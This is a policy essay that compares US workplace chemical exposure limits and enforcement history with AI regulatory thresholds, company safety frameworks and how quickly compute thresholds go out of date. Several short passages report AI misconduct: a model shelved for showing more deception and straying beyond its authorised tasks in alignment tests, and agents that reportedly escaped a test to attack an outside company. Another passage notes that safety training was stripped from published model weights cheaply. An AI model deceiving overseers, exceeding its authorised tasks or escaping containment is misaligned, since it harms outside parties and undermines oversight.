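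An AI developer needs a similar margin because someone else may get more out of the model than its testers did. Folkerts and colleagues found that a tenfold larger computing budget raised performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent. If the threshold were a score of 100, a developer allowing for a user with ten times its computing budget would have to act at a score of about 63, since 63 × 1.59 ≈ 100. New tools and further training would justify a wider margin.

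Once an employer finds a hazard, hygienists rank the possible remedies. FACOSH's *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor* gives the usual order. The employer should first try to stop using the substance, then to replace it with a safer one, then to install engineering controls such as local ventilation. Training, safer working practices and job rotation come next, and masks are the last resort. OSHA's rules also require employers to use feasible engineering or administrative controls before they rely on respirators. A simple mask may cut exposure to a tenth while the worker has it on. If the worker takes it off for 10 percent of the shift, the average exposure is

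0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

of the concentration in the room, almost twice what the mask seems to promise. Ventilation does not depend on anyone remembering to wear it.

The same ranking is useful for AI. A developer that keeps detailed pathogen research out of the training data is trying to remove the hazard. Keeping the weights on its own servers and filtering requests is closer to ventilation. Telling hospitals and software companies to strengthen their own defences is like handing out masks, because each of them has to succeed separately. Refusal training could belong at more than one level, because users of a hosted model usually can't remove it but users of published weights can. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

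Hazard labelling informs workers and employers without telling them what to do. Safety data sheets must show ACGIH's recommended limit (the TLV) beside the legal limit (the PEL), so an employer who buys toluene can see that the recommended limit is a tenth of the legal one. But more information isn't always clearer. *OSHA's annotated PELs and OELs* (Markiewicz, 2014), a safety consultant's column, describes a manufacturer's 34-page data sheet for styrene that took three pages to list the world's exposure limits but left out a proposed European warning about harm to unborn children. The long reports that AI developers publish with new models have the same weakness, since a customer may struggle to find the result that matters.

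Control banding lets an employer choose controls for a chemical that has no exposure limit, without a dose-response curve or an air sample. Drug companies pioneered it, and Britain's safety regulator turned it into a tool for small firms. The employer looks up the type of harm on the label, then answers questions about how much of the chemical the job uses and how easily it gets into the air. The answers determine the control strategy, such as good general ventilation or a sealed process.

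Toh and Jain propose a very similar approach for AI, although they don't compare it with control banding. They would assign each system to one of three tiers based on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record. Each system would go in the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. A system that can work for long periods with authority to act on the outside world would move towards the top tier even if its test scores were moderate. If a developer hadn't yet shown that its safeguards worked, the regulator could place the system one tier higher until the developer did so. This approach suits hazards that nobody can quantify, though somebody still has to decide where each tier begins.

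Some organisations adopt stricter limits than the law requires. FACOSH found that the State Department and the Army used the TLV wherever it was lower than the PEL. The Navy's first choice was OSHA's 1989 limits, which the court had struck down. FACOSH wanted every federal agency to use the most protective feasible limit and to require the same of its contractors. A government could likewise refuse to buy AI services from a developer that didn't meet a stricter standard, without having to prove in court that the standard should bind everyone.

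### The general duty clause

The general duty clause of the 1970 Act requires an employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears appeals against OSHA's citations, lists what the government must prove in *Secretary of Labor v. General Dynamics Land System Division, Inc*:

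1. A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. The employer had a feasible way to remove it or materially reduce it.

Under OSHA's regulations, an employer who complies with a specific standard also satisfies the general duty, but only for the conditions the standard covers. The General Dynamics case tested the limits of this rule.

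The company built M-1 tanks in Detroit, where workers cleaned up leaked oil with a freon solvent. They sometimes poured in 4 to 15 gallons at once and then climbed into compartments with little or no ventilation. The legal limit was 1,000 ppm averaged over eight hours, with no short-term limit. Ten minutes at 40,000 ppm followed by clean air would average

40,000 × (10/60) / 8 ≈ 833 ppm,

which was legal, although people become dizzy and lose coordination at 2,500 to 5,000 ppm.

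Freon fumes knocked out a worker in an assembly-line pit in August 1982. In July 1983, another lost consciousness while a rotating turret trapped him in a tank. That September a third, Charles Paling, collapsed in a driver's compartment and spent six days in hospital. A supervisor sent Paling's partner back into the same tank within 45 minutes of the rescue, without testing the air. Another worker died from solvent fumes while the Labor Department was investigating.

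The department cited General Dynamics under both the freon limit and the general duty clause. A judge threw out the first charge because the government hadn't proved that anyone's average exposure was above 1,000 ppm, and the second because a specific standard already covered freon. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected the second ruling. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, the court held that an employer that knows a standard won't protect workers from a particular hazard must protect them even if it follows the standard. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, and OSHRC eventually upheld the citation.

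The ruling can be read broadly or narrowly. Its general language would cover any employer who knows that a PEL is too weak, including one whose workers breathe 400 ppm of n-hexane every day. But the case concerned brief, intense exposure, which the eight-hour limit was never designed to control. The Department of Justice also defended the result on the narrower ground. An employer could therefore argue that meeting a PEL is still legally sufficient for the long-term exposure it was written to control.

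Markiewicz used styrene to show how awkward the broader reading would be. In his example, OSHA measures an average of 62.5 ppm in a plant, below the PEL of 100 ppm. If nobody is ill, he thinks the plant has complied. If a doctor links a worker's bronchitis to styrene, the effective limit drops to 50 ppm. If a worker with ten years of exposure has lost hearing, the limit is probably 20 ppm, which the styrene industry itself recommended, though OSHA had never cited anyone on that basis. This is one consultant's opinion, but if he is right, the employer's duty depends on what it knows, and it may not learn enough until somebody has been hurt.

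### Why OSHA rarely uses it

OSHA seldom relies on outside limits in general duty cases. OSHA (2003) reported only five such citations in two years and described TLVs as guidelines that government agents should not enforce as rules in their own right. According to Safety+Health magazine, *Enforcement Policy for Respiratory Hazards Not Covered by OSHA Permissible Exposure Limits* (Stille, 2018) advises regional offices to send a hazard alert letter instead of a citation unless the case file proves all four elements of a general duty violation. The letter warns the employer about the danger but imposes no fine.

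OSHA was just as cautious when it published the table of stricter limits. David Michaels, then its head, called the table "strictly informational and enforcement neutral", according to ISHN's *The truth that sickens and kills*. Employers weren't entirely reassured. A legal article on Mondaq pointed to a recent citation in Wisconsin and asked whether companies could still rely on PELs.

The caution is a matter of principle as well as practicality. In a case about a chemical used to harden plastics, OSHRC recalled that Congress had discouraged reliance on the clause because it gives employers "little advance warning of what specifically is required". A manager can design a ventilation system to reach 50 ppm much more easily than one to reach whatever level a judge will later consider adequate.

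The General Dynamics case also shows how an employer's own precautions can count against it. In April 1983 the company issued a safety bulletin that told workers to use no more than a pint of freon unless they had ventilation. Its report on the July accident advised against using large amounts in a confined area. These documents were sensible, but they were also good evidence that the company recognised the hazard, so a lawyer might advise the next company to write less down. Because the second element counts what the industry knows, a company gains less by staying silent.

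### Who writes the recommended limits

Critics have doubted the independence of the TLVs, which a regulator might prefer if federal limits are too weak. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that unpublished company communications played an important part in ACGIH's justification of limits for 104 substances and were the only basis for 15. Chemical company employees serving as consultants to the committee had taken the lead on limits for their own employers' products.

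Company data may be correct. A manufacturer may be the only body that has tested a new chemical, and a committee that refused its data might have had nothing to use. But other scientists couldn't check unpublished results, and the people who supplied them had an interest in a higher limit.

In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) reviewed the studies of workers and volunteers that ACGIH had cited in 1976. Most of the studies with exposure at or below the TLV had found ill effects, and in some everyone exposed was affected. The TLVs closely matched the exposures in the cited studies but had little relation to how many people fell ill. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the limits reflected the exposure levels industry had thought it could achieve.

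The weak correlation with illness is a less serious criticism of the limits than it seems. If ACGIH had set every limit at exactly the same level of risk, the share of workers harmed at the limit would be the same for every substance, and there would be no correlation. The finding that many studies reported harm at or below the limit is a more serious criticism, because ACGIH says a TLV protects nearly all workers.

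ACGIH maintains that it considers only health and never intended its values as legal standards. It has also long warned that a small share of workers may react at concentrations below a TLV, and it later adopted rules on conflicts of interest. Its later revisions give it some support. FACOSH counted more than 200 TLVs that ACGIH lowered between 1968 and 2011, and only about half a dozen that it raised. ACGIH may have learned from new evidence, or its early limits may have been too lax, or both. Unfortunately, OSHA made those early limits law.

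NIOSH is a government agency without the same ties to industry, but it depends on the government of the day. In April 2025 the US health department sent layoff notices to most of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 staff. The department withdrew some within weeks and reportedly the rest in January 2026. After months without much of its staff, NIOSH can't easily revise old recommendations, such as its figure for toluene, which dates from 1973.

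### Company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks resemble TLVs: private experts write them, they often exceed legal requirements, and much of the evidence behind them is confidential. Toh and Jain note that letting developers classify their own models is fast but lacks independent verification, while legal thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. In one respect, the frameworks are less independent than TLVs ever were. Company employees influenced ACGIH's committee, but the committee was made up of outside hygienists, whereas an AI company writes its own framework, tests its own model against it and decides whether to sell the model.

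The frameworks can still affect what a company releases. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception than before and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. No US statute sets a passing score for such tests, so OpenAI gave up the launch to meet its own standard. This one case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival were far ahead, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

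Companies have also changed their standards when those standards became inconvenient. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its central promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A company may have good reasons for such changes, since a promise that only one developer keeps may do little for safety. But these cases fit the pattern Roach and Rappaport saw in the TLVs, where the standard ends up close to what industry finds achievable.

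The same method would work for AI. An outside researcher could list every change to a company's thresholds and compare its date with when new evidence about the danger appeared and when the company was about to release a model that would have failed the old threshold. If most changes followed the evidence, the frameworks would deserve more trust.

Several promises have already become law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. California made this compulsory for large developers the following year, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have committed to much of what the frameworks contain.

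| Practice in company frameworks | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Having a written framework | Required and published | Required, and sent to the AI Office |
| Choosing the thresholds | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, within listed risks |
| Using outside testers | Developer must say how it uses them | Required, with exceptions |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Required |
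| Holding back a model whose risks are unacceptable | Not required by the statute itself | Required, by the developer's own criteria |

The law has mostly adopted the procedures and left companies to set the standards. SB 53 penalises large developers that depart from their published frameworks, which makes them more likely to keep their promises but also encourages them to promise less. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

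### A general duty for AI developers

A statute could require every AI developer to take feasible precautions against recognised hazards that are likely to cause serious harm, whether or not its model crosses a threshold. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face suggests how this might work. The state's claim that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable is about OpenAI's conduct and does not depend on a numerical threshold. California sued only in November 2026, so it is too early to say whether existing law can deal with harm that the thresholds miss.

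Applying the four elements of OSHA's clause would give a mixed result. The hazard is clear, since agents with hacking skills could reach an outside company's computers. Feasible precautions also existed, because OpenAI could have isolated the test more thoroughly, though this would have made it less realistic. It is harder to prove that OpenAI recognized the hazard. Its framework listed cyberattacks as a danger, but OpenAI could reply that it expected criminals to misuse its models, not that its own agents would attack an outside company during a test. Much would depend on which earlier incidents its staff knew about by July.

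The case would probably fail on the third element, because OSHA's clause applies to death and serious physical harm, and the reported damage was to a company's security. An AI version would need a wider definition of harm, covering at least major intrusions and large financial losses. It would also have to protect the public, whereas OSHA's clause protects only employees.

The main advantage of a general duty is that it covers dangers no legislator thought to list. If a developer discovered that its model was manipulating vulnerable users into giving away their savings, it would have to act even if no rule listed manipulation. The duty would also cover an efficient model that stayed below every compute threshold, and such gaps in the rules appear faster in AI than in chemistry.

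Lack of notice is a more serious problem for AI than it was for General Dynamics, which could have called any competent hygienist and learned how to ventilate a confined space. AI developers have no comparable settled practice to consult, and experts disagree about which precautions work. A jury that knows how an incident ended may also overestimate how foreseeable it was. A small developer with no legal department might abandon a harmless product because it can't tell what the duty requires.

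A regulator could use alerts like OSHA's hazard alert letters to give notice of a hazard without writing a full standard. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, for example, it could send every large developer a public alert describing how the agents got out and which forms of isolation would have stopped them. No developer could then claim that the hazard was unknown. The regulator could fine a company that ignored the alert and then had a similar incident, but to fine the company that had the first incident, it would need stronger evidence that the hazard was already recognized. An alert might take weeks, whereas OSHA's standards take years. Developers should be able to dispute an alert, since otherwise the regulator could make binding rules by letter and avoid the scrutiny that courts give to a standard.

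### Whether meeting a threshold should be a defence

Developers would like the law to guarantee that they can't be held liable for a model below a threshold, and there is a reasonable case for this. A company that pays for thorough tests, publishes the results and follows the rules should be able to predict its legal position. Without some protection, it might conclude that testing only produces evidence for future plaintiffs. A defence would reward companies that look for problems.

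But a complete defence would let a developer use an outdated threshold to excuse harm it knew about. If compliance with the PEL for n-hexane were a complete defence, an employer could expose workers to 499 ppm, watch them lose feeling in their hands and not be liable. In injury claims, US courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that the defendant took reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more. Markiewicz reports that some lawyers expected OSHA's published table of stricter limits to help people outside the workforce bring such claims.

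OSHA's rule that a standard protects an employer only for the conditions it covers would be a good starting point for AI. A developer whose model scored below a threshold for biological weapons could rely on that result against a claim that the model had helped make one, but not against a claim that its agents had broken into a bank's computers. The protection should also cover only the tools, budget and form of access used in the tests.

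A developer should get no protection from the fact that its model falls below a compute threshold. The threshold sets which models must be examined, so a model below it may never have been examined. Similarly, OSHA never set a limit for diacetyl, but an employer whose workers breathe it can't cite that as proof that the air is safe.

The defence should also end when the developer learns that the threshold does not protect people, as it did for General Dynamics. But if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could keep its defence by barely monitoring its models. The law should therefore also count what the rest of the industry recognises, as OSHA's clause does, so that one developer's published incident would put the others on notice.

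## Revising the limit as knowledge and technology change

Any chemical limit or AI threshold eventually needs revising, because toxicologists learn more about chemicals and AI developers find ways to do more with less computing. OSHA has tried only once to revise a large part of its list of exposure limits. It went from proposal to final rule in about seven months, and a federal appeals court threw the rule out three and a half years later.

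### The 1989 update

By 1988 OSHA had issued 24 standards for individual substances in 17 years. It estimated that at that pace, reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades, and that it would never catch up with new ones. It therefore decided to address hundreds of substances at once, choosing those with a current ACGIH TLV stricter than the PEL, or with a current TLV but no PEL.

The final rule of January 1989 covered 428 substances. It tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. OSHA (1993) reported that it had left 51 others unchanged and raised one. About 90 percent of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's.

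OSHA sorted the substances into 18 groups by their main health effect, such as nerve damage or irritation of the eyes and nose. It discussed more than 2,000 studies and looked for signs of harm at concentrations that the existing limits allowed. Where it found harm, it chose a lower limit by judgement, often with a safety factor. It calculated the risk only for carcinogens. It also surveyed 5,700 firms, its largest survey until then, to learn what limits employers could meet. It predicted that the new limits would prevent 683 deaths a year.

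Most of industry and labour supported the update, but some trade associations and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, went to court. The associations complained that OSHA had lumped too many substances together and that 47 days was too little time to comment before the hearing. The unions thought several limits were too weak, and objected that the rule did not require employers to monitor the air or offer medical examinations. Together they challenged 23 of the 428 limits, but in July 1992 the court struck down all 428.

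### Why the court struck down every limit

In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992), the court held that nothing in the 1970 Act stopped OSHA from covering many substances in one rule, but that each limit had to "be able to stand independently". For each substance, OSHA had to show a significant risk at the old limit and show that each industry using the substance could feasibly meet the new one, but it had mostly done neither.

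The new limit for bismuth telluride seemed to depend on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times that concentration. OSHA cited no studies for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. The court accepted that OSHA had probably shown that most of the 428 substances were dangerous at some level, but found it hadn't shown that they were dangerous at the levels workers were breathing. Other limits were too lax. OSHA estimated that its limit for vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would still allow 40 deaths per 1,000 workers. It said it had lacked the time to study a lower limit, but didn't argue that one was infeasible.

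OSHA's evidence on cost was too coarse. For the solvent perchloroethylene, it compared what dry cleaners would have to spend with the profits of the whole "personal services" sector, which includes funeral homes, barbers and shoe repairers. The dry cleaners claimed the true burden was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA did no analysis for factories that use the same solvent to remove grease from metal.

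This reasoning has considerable merit, because if combining substances lowered the standard of proof, an agency could escape its obligations by writing bigger rules. The court was also fairly lenient with OSHA on other points. It agreed that severe irritation can count as material harm, let OSHA use ACGIH's list to decide which substances to cover, and allowed it to rely on ACGIH's evidence if it made its own findings on risk and feasibility. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect".

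She objected to the remedy, and her argument was more persuasive than the court's. She wanted the unchallenged limits to stay in force while OSHA reconsidered the others. The court replied, in effect, that the whole rule had the same faults. That may be true, but nobody had challenged 405 of the limits, and striking them down restored older ones backed by even less analysis. If OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year was right and nothing else had changed, the return to the old limits would have caused about 22,500 deaths over the 33 years since. The actual number is probably much lower, because exposure to some substances has fallen and some employers voluntarily kept to the stricter limits.

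An AI statute could avoid this outcome by telling courts to judge each threshold separately and leave the unchallenged ones in force. Courts sometimes return a flawed rule to an agency without cancelling it, but a legislature that wants this should say so in the statute.

The court conceded that a mass update might be "the only practical way" to make a much-needed revision. In that case, it said, OSHA had to ask Congress for the power to do one, which Congress has not granted.

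### What OSHA managed afterwards

From 22 March 1993, OSHA enforced only the rule's "transitional" limits, the 1971 values, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. OSHA had promised the court that it would soon reconsider four substances, including vinyl bromide and trichloroethylene, in its next round of updates. That round, attempted in 1995, shrank from 60 substances to seven and ended without a rule.

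OSHA said it abandoned the 1995 attempt partly because exposure to carbon disulfide and hydrazine had fallen substantially since 1989. Setting aside chemicals for this reason is a sensible use of a small staff, but it leaves the old limit in place for any employer whose exposures haven't fallen. The PEL for carbon disulfide is still 20 times what NIOSH and ACGIH recommend.

By the time OSHA asked the public for ideas in 2014, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had written in support of updating the permissible exposure limits (PELs), and industrial hygienists had named the update their first priority. Agreement that the list was out of date did not help much, because OSHA still had to make the legally required findings for each limit. OSHA did point to one easier route. In 2009 another appeals court had allowed it to show feasibility for a type of work done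 across many industries, rather than for each industry separately, but no general update followed OSHA's 2014 request.

OSHA has therefore continued to regulate substances individually. The starting points in the table differ, so the durations are only roughly comparable.

| Substance | What began the process | Final rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Emergency rule, 1977 | 1987 | 10 |
| Methylene chloride | Union petition, 1985 | 1997 | 12 |
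| Hexavalent chromium | Petition from a union and a consumer group, 1993 | 2006 | 13 |
| Crystalline silica | Entry on OSHA's agenda, 1997 | 2016 | 19 |
| Beryllium | Union petition, 1999 | 2017 | 18 |

Even these took outside pressure. OSHA finished the chromium rule only after a court ordered it to and set a deadline.

A case from mining shows that a rule can change a great deal while its number stays the same. Mines have their own regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which adopted a silica limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024, with an action level of 25. A court then suspended the compliance deadlines, and in April 2026 MSHA said it would delay enforcing the new requirements. On 10 November it proposed to keep both numbers but revise the rules on air monitoring, medical checks, record-keeping and respirators, according to Occupational Health & Safety's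 *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). MSHA says the changes will protect miners better. Someone who followed only the limit would think nothing had happened since 2024. Similarly, a government could rewrite the duties that an AI law's compute threshold triggers without changing the threshold.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

A PEL goes out of date because scientists learn more. Toluene at 200 ppm does the same harm as it did in 1971, so the known error in the limit, though large, will grow only if new evidence turns up. A compute threshold goes out of date for the same reason and also because technology changes. Developers need fewer operations each year to train a model of a given ability, so the same number of operations produces a more dangerous model.

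Suppose the compute needed for some ability falls by a factor g each year. After t years it has fallen by gᵗ, so a threshold that was right at the start is too high by the same factor. It is tenfold too high when gᵗ = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

The best-known estimate of g comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of text prediction, and estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, so a threshold is ten times too high after 2.2 years. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which they widened to 2 to 22 months in the conference version. With the wider range, a threshold would become ten times too high after anywhere from seven months to six years.

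Later work hasn't narrowed this estimate much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 for g. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same estimated capability with different amounts of compute, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there were so few models to compare.

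Part of the disagreement is about scale. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves 10 percent on a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence of this effect. Other researchers had put ten years of progress at a factor of 22,000, but for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations the factor might be only about 20. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer, the design on which today's language models are built, alone accounted for 72 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. So g is an average over a few large jumps and many years of slow progress, and a regulator can't count on it to be steady.

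Better data, as well as better methods, has made training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

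| Basis of the estimate | g | Years until the threshold is tenfold too high |
|---|---|---|
| Very small models (10¹⁶ operations) | 1.35 | 7.7 |
| Small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Low end of the usual range | 2 | 3.3 |
| Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| High end of the usual range | 6 | 1.3 |
| Matched capability, few models | 10 | 1.0 |

The first two rows matter least for law, since the legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and the gains seem larger at that scale. A reasonable guess is one to three and a half years. Most of these estimates are also based on how well a model predicts text or answers fairly easy questions, and many leave out the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly than they suggest.

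President Biden chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If g is 3, a developer could now match what 10²⁶ operations would have bought then with about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as one would expect if something like this has happened. It took 35 years, from 1971 to 2006, for the PEL for toluene to become ten times ACGIH's value. At g = 3, a compute threshold would be ten times too high in 2.1 years. If revising it took 13 years, as it did for hexavalent chromium, it would be too high by a factor of 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. g could hardly stay at 3 for 13 years, but the calculation shows why a compute threshold revised at OSHA's pace would be useless.

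### A different figure for the price of running a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is the price a customer pays to have a finished model answer the questions. It also falls when chips get cheaper or developers find ways to run models more efficiently, neither of which changes how many operations the training took. It would therefore be a mistake to use 13 as g, which would imply that a threshold becomes tenfold too high in under 11 months.

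The 13-fold figure matters for capability thresholds. Suppose a rule applies to any model that can complete a described attack with $10,000 of computing. If prices keep falling at that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 this year will cost about $770 next year. A model that was exempt because the attack would have cost $100,000 could come under the rule within a year, with no further training. Models may therefore need retesting against a capability threshold more often than a compute threshold needs revising, even though the danger the capability threshold describes stays the same.

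### Whether training efficiency has sped up

All these values of g come from data that ends in 2025 or earlier. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before. If better methods caused this, g has risen and thresholds are becoming outdated faster than the table suggests. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the trend doesn't separate the two effects, so it can't be used to calculate a new value of g.

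In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the break in the trend was a one-off because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The company's president described a model from around March 2026 similarly. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate. Joining METR's two trend lines gives a fall of roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one.

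The data may also be less reliable than the chart makes them look. thezvi reports that OpenAI measured loss on a fairly small sample of text, and that its figures may not account for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. Either way, a threshold that depends on g works only if someone estimates g regularly, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

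### More ordinary models cross the line

Better methods let developers train dangerous models with less compute than a fixed threshold, while growing budgets also bring ordinary models above it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A developer whose runs grew at that rate would go from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold in ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.4 years. By then its model might be well behind the best and do nothing that a free, downloadable model couldn't do.

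Most of this drift comes from companies spending more, and cheaper chips alone would cause it much more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a training run of a fixed size takes nearly nine years to fall to a tenth of its cost.

Chemical limits don't have this difficulty, because factories don't routinely put more benzene into the air each year. For AI, the two trends call for opposite corrections. Raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers want, would exempt more ordinary models, while a threshold of 10²⁵ in American law, which Anthropic wants, would cover models trained more efficiently. Each change makes the other problem worse, which is another reason to use compute only to decide who must run tests, and to let developers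 whose models test as harmless leave the system at little expense.

### Ways to keep a threshold current

The AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act. This kind of rule takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and the Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. This process is far quicker than passing a new law. But the Commission has no timetable for revisions, so it may leave the threshold unchanged for years. When it does act, companies and governments that want a weaker rule can lobby one institution instead of a whole legislature.

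California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The department can't make the changes itself, and the legislature can ignore its recommendations. New York's oversight office will be in the same position. Public recommendations make inaction easier to see, but NIOSH spent decades sending OSHA recommendations that never became limits.

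Another option is a relative threshold, which follows the leading models automatically. A law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Ordinary models would drop out as the frontier advanced, so the regulator could concentrate on the few models that may have abilities nobody has seen before. But a relative threshold handles known dangers badly. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the compute needed to train a model that can help make a weapon falls threefold, the ratio of the threshold to that compute grows 15-fold a year. A threshold that started in the right place would be ten times too high in about ten months. One company's enormous training run could also exempt all its rivals, and the regulator would have to know the size of that run, which companies often keep secret.

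A legislature could instead write the expected decline into the law and divide the threshold by, say, three every year, without anyone having to act. But an error in the assumed rate compounds. If g were really 2, the threshold would be about eight times too low after five years and would cover many developers unnecessarily. If g were 6, it would be 32 times too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also notes that as a threshold falls, inspectors have to monitor ever more computing to catch the same ability.

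If a threshold expires after two years, the legislature must revisit it to keep it, so an outdated number can't stay in force through neglect. But opponents would only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than repealing it, and a deadlocked legislature would leave no threshold at all. OSHA's law let the agency adopt limits quickly for only two years but set no expiry date for the limits themselves. The list would have been easier to keep current if the limits had expired and the power to adopt them quickly had lasted.

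Automatically adopting an expert body's values would have kept the PELs much closer to the science. If Congress had provided that each new TLV became law, the legal limit for toluene would have fallen to 20 ppm in 2006. The 1989 rule came close to doing this, though not automatically, and the objections to that rule apply here too. ACGIH wrote in the introduction to its list that some values protected health, while others were meant to give reasonable freedom from irritation or nuisance, so not all of them were based on the test in the Act. Company employees had also helped to write some of them. Companies would try harder to influence a body whose advice automatically became law.

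US courts are also wary of letting a private group make binding rules. In the 2025 case about the Federal Communications Commission, the Supreme Court let a private company help run a subsidy fund because the commission kept the final say. A law could leave the final say with the regulator by requiring it to publish each new value that experts recommend and adopt it within six months unless it gives reasons for refusing. AI has no equivalent of ACGIH to recommend the values. The Frontier Model Forum has the expertise, but its members are the companies the thresholds would bind, so a government institute would be a better choice, provided it has enough staff and access to the models.

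These mechanisms differ most in who benefits when nobody acts. Under OSHA's law, delay keeps the old limit in place, so an employer who prefers it gains from lawsuits and unfinished studies. Delay ends a rule that has an expiry date, but makes a rule with a scheduled decline stricter, which gives the companies, who hold most of the evidence about g, a reason to produce it. A scheduled decline seems best for a threshold that only triggers testing. The regulator could correct the rate each year using what developers submit, and a floor could keep the threshold from falling low enough to cover university laboratories.

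Automatic changes would be harder to justify for a threshold that keeps a product off the market, because they could do real damage without any finding to support them. The regulator should have to give reasons for each change to such a threshold, whether it tightens or loosens the rule. Requiring reasons only for tightening would invite the pressure that has already loosened several company frameworks, while the reverse would leave rules in place for models that had proved harmless.
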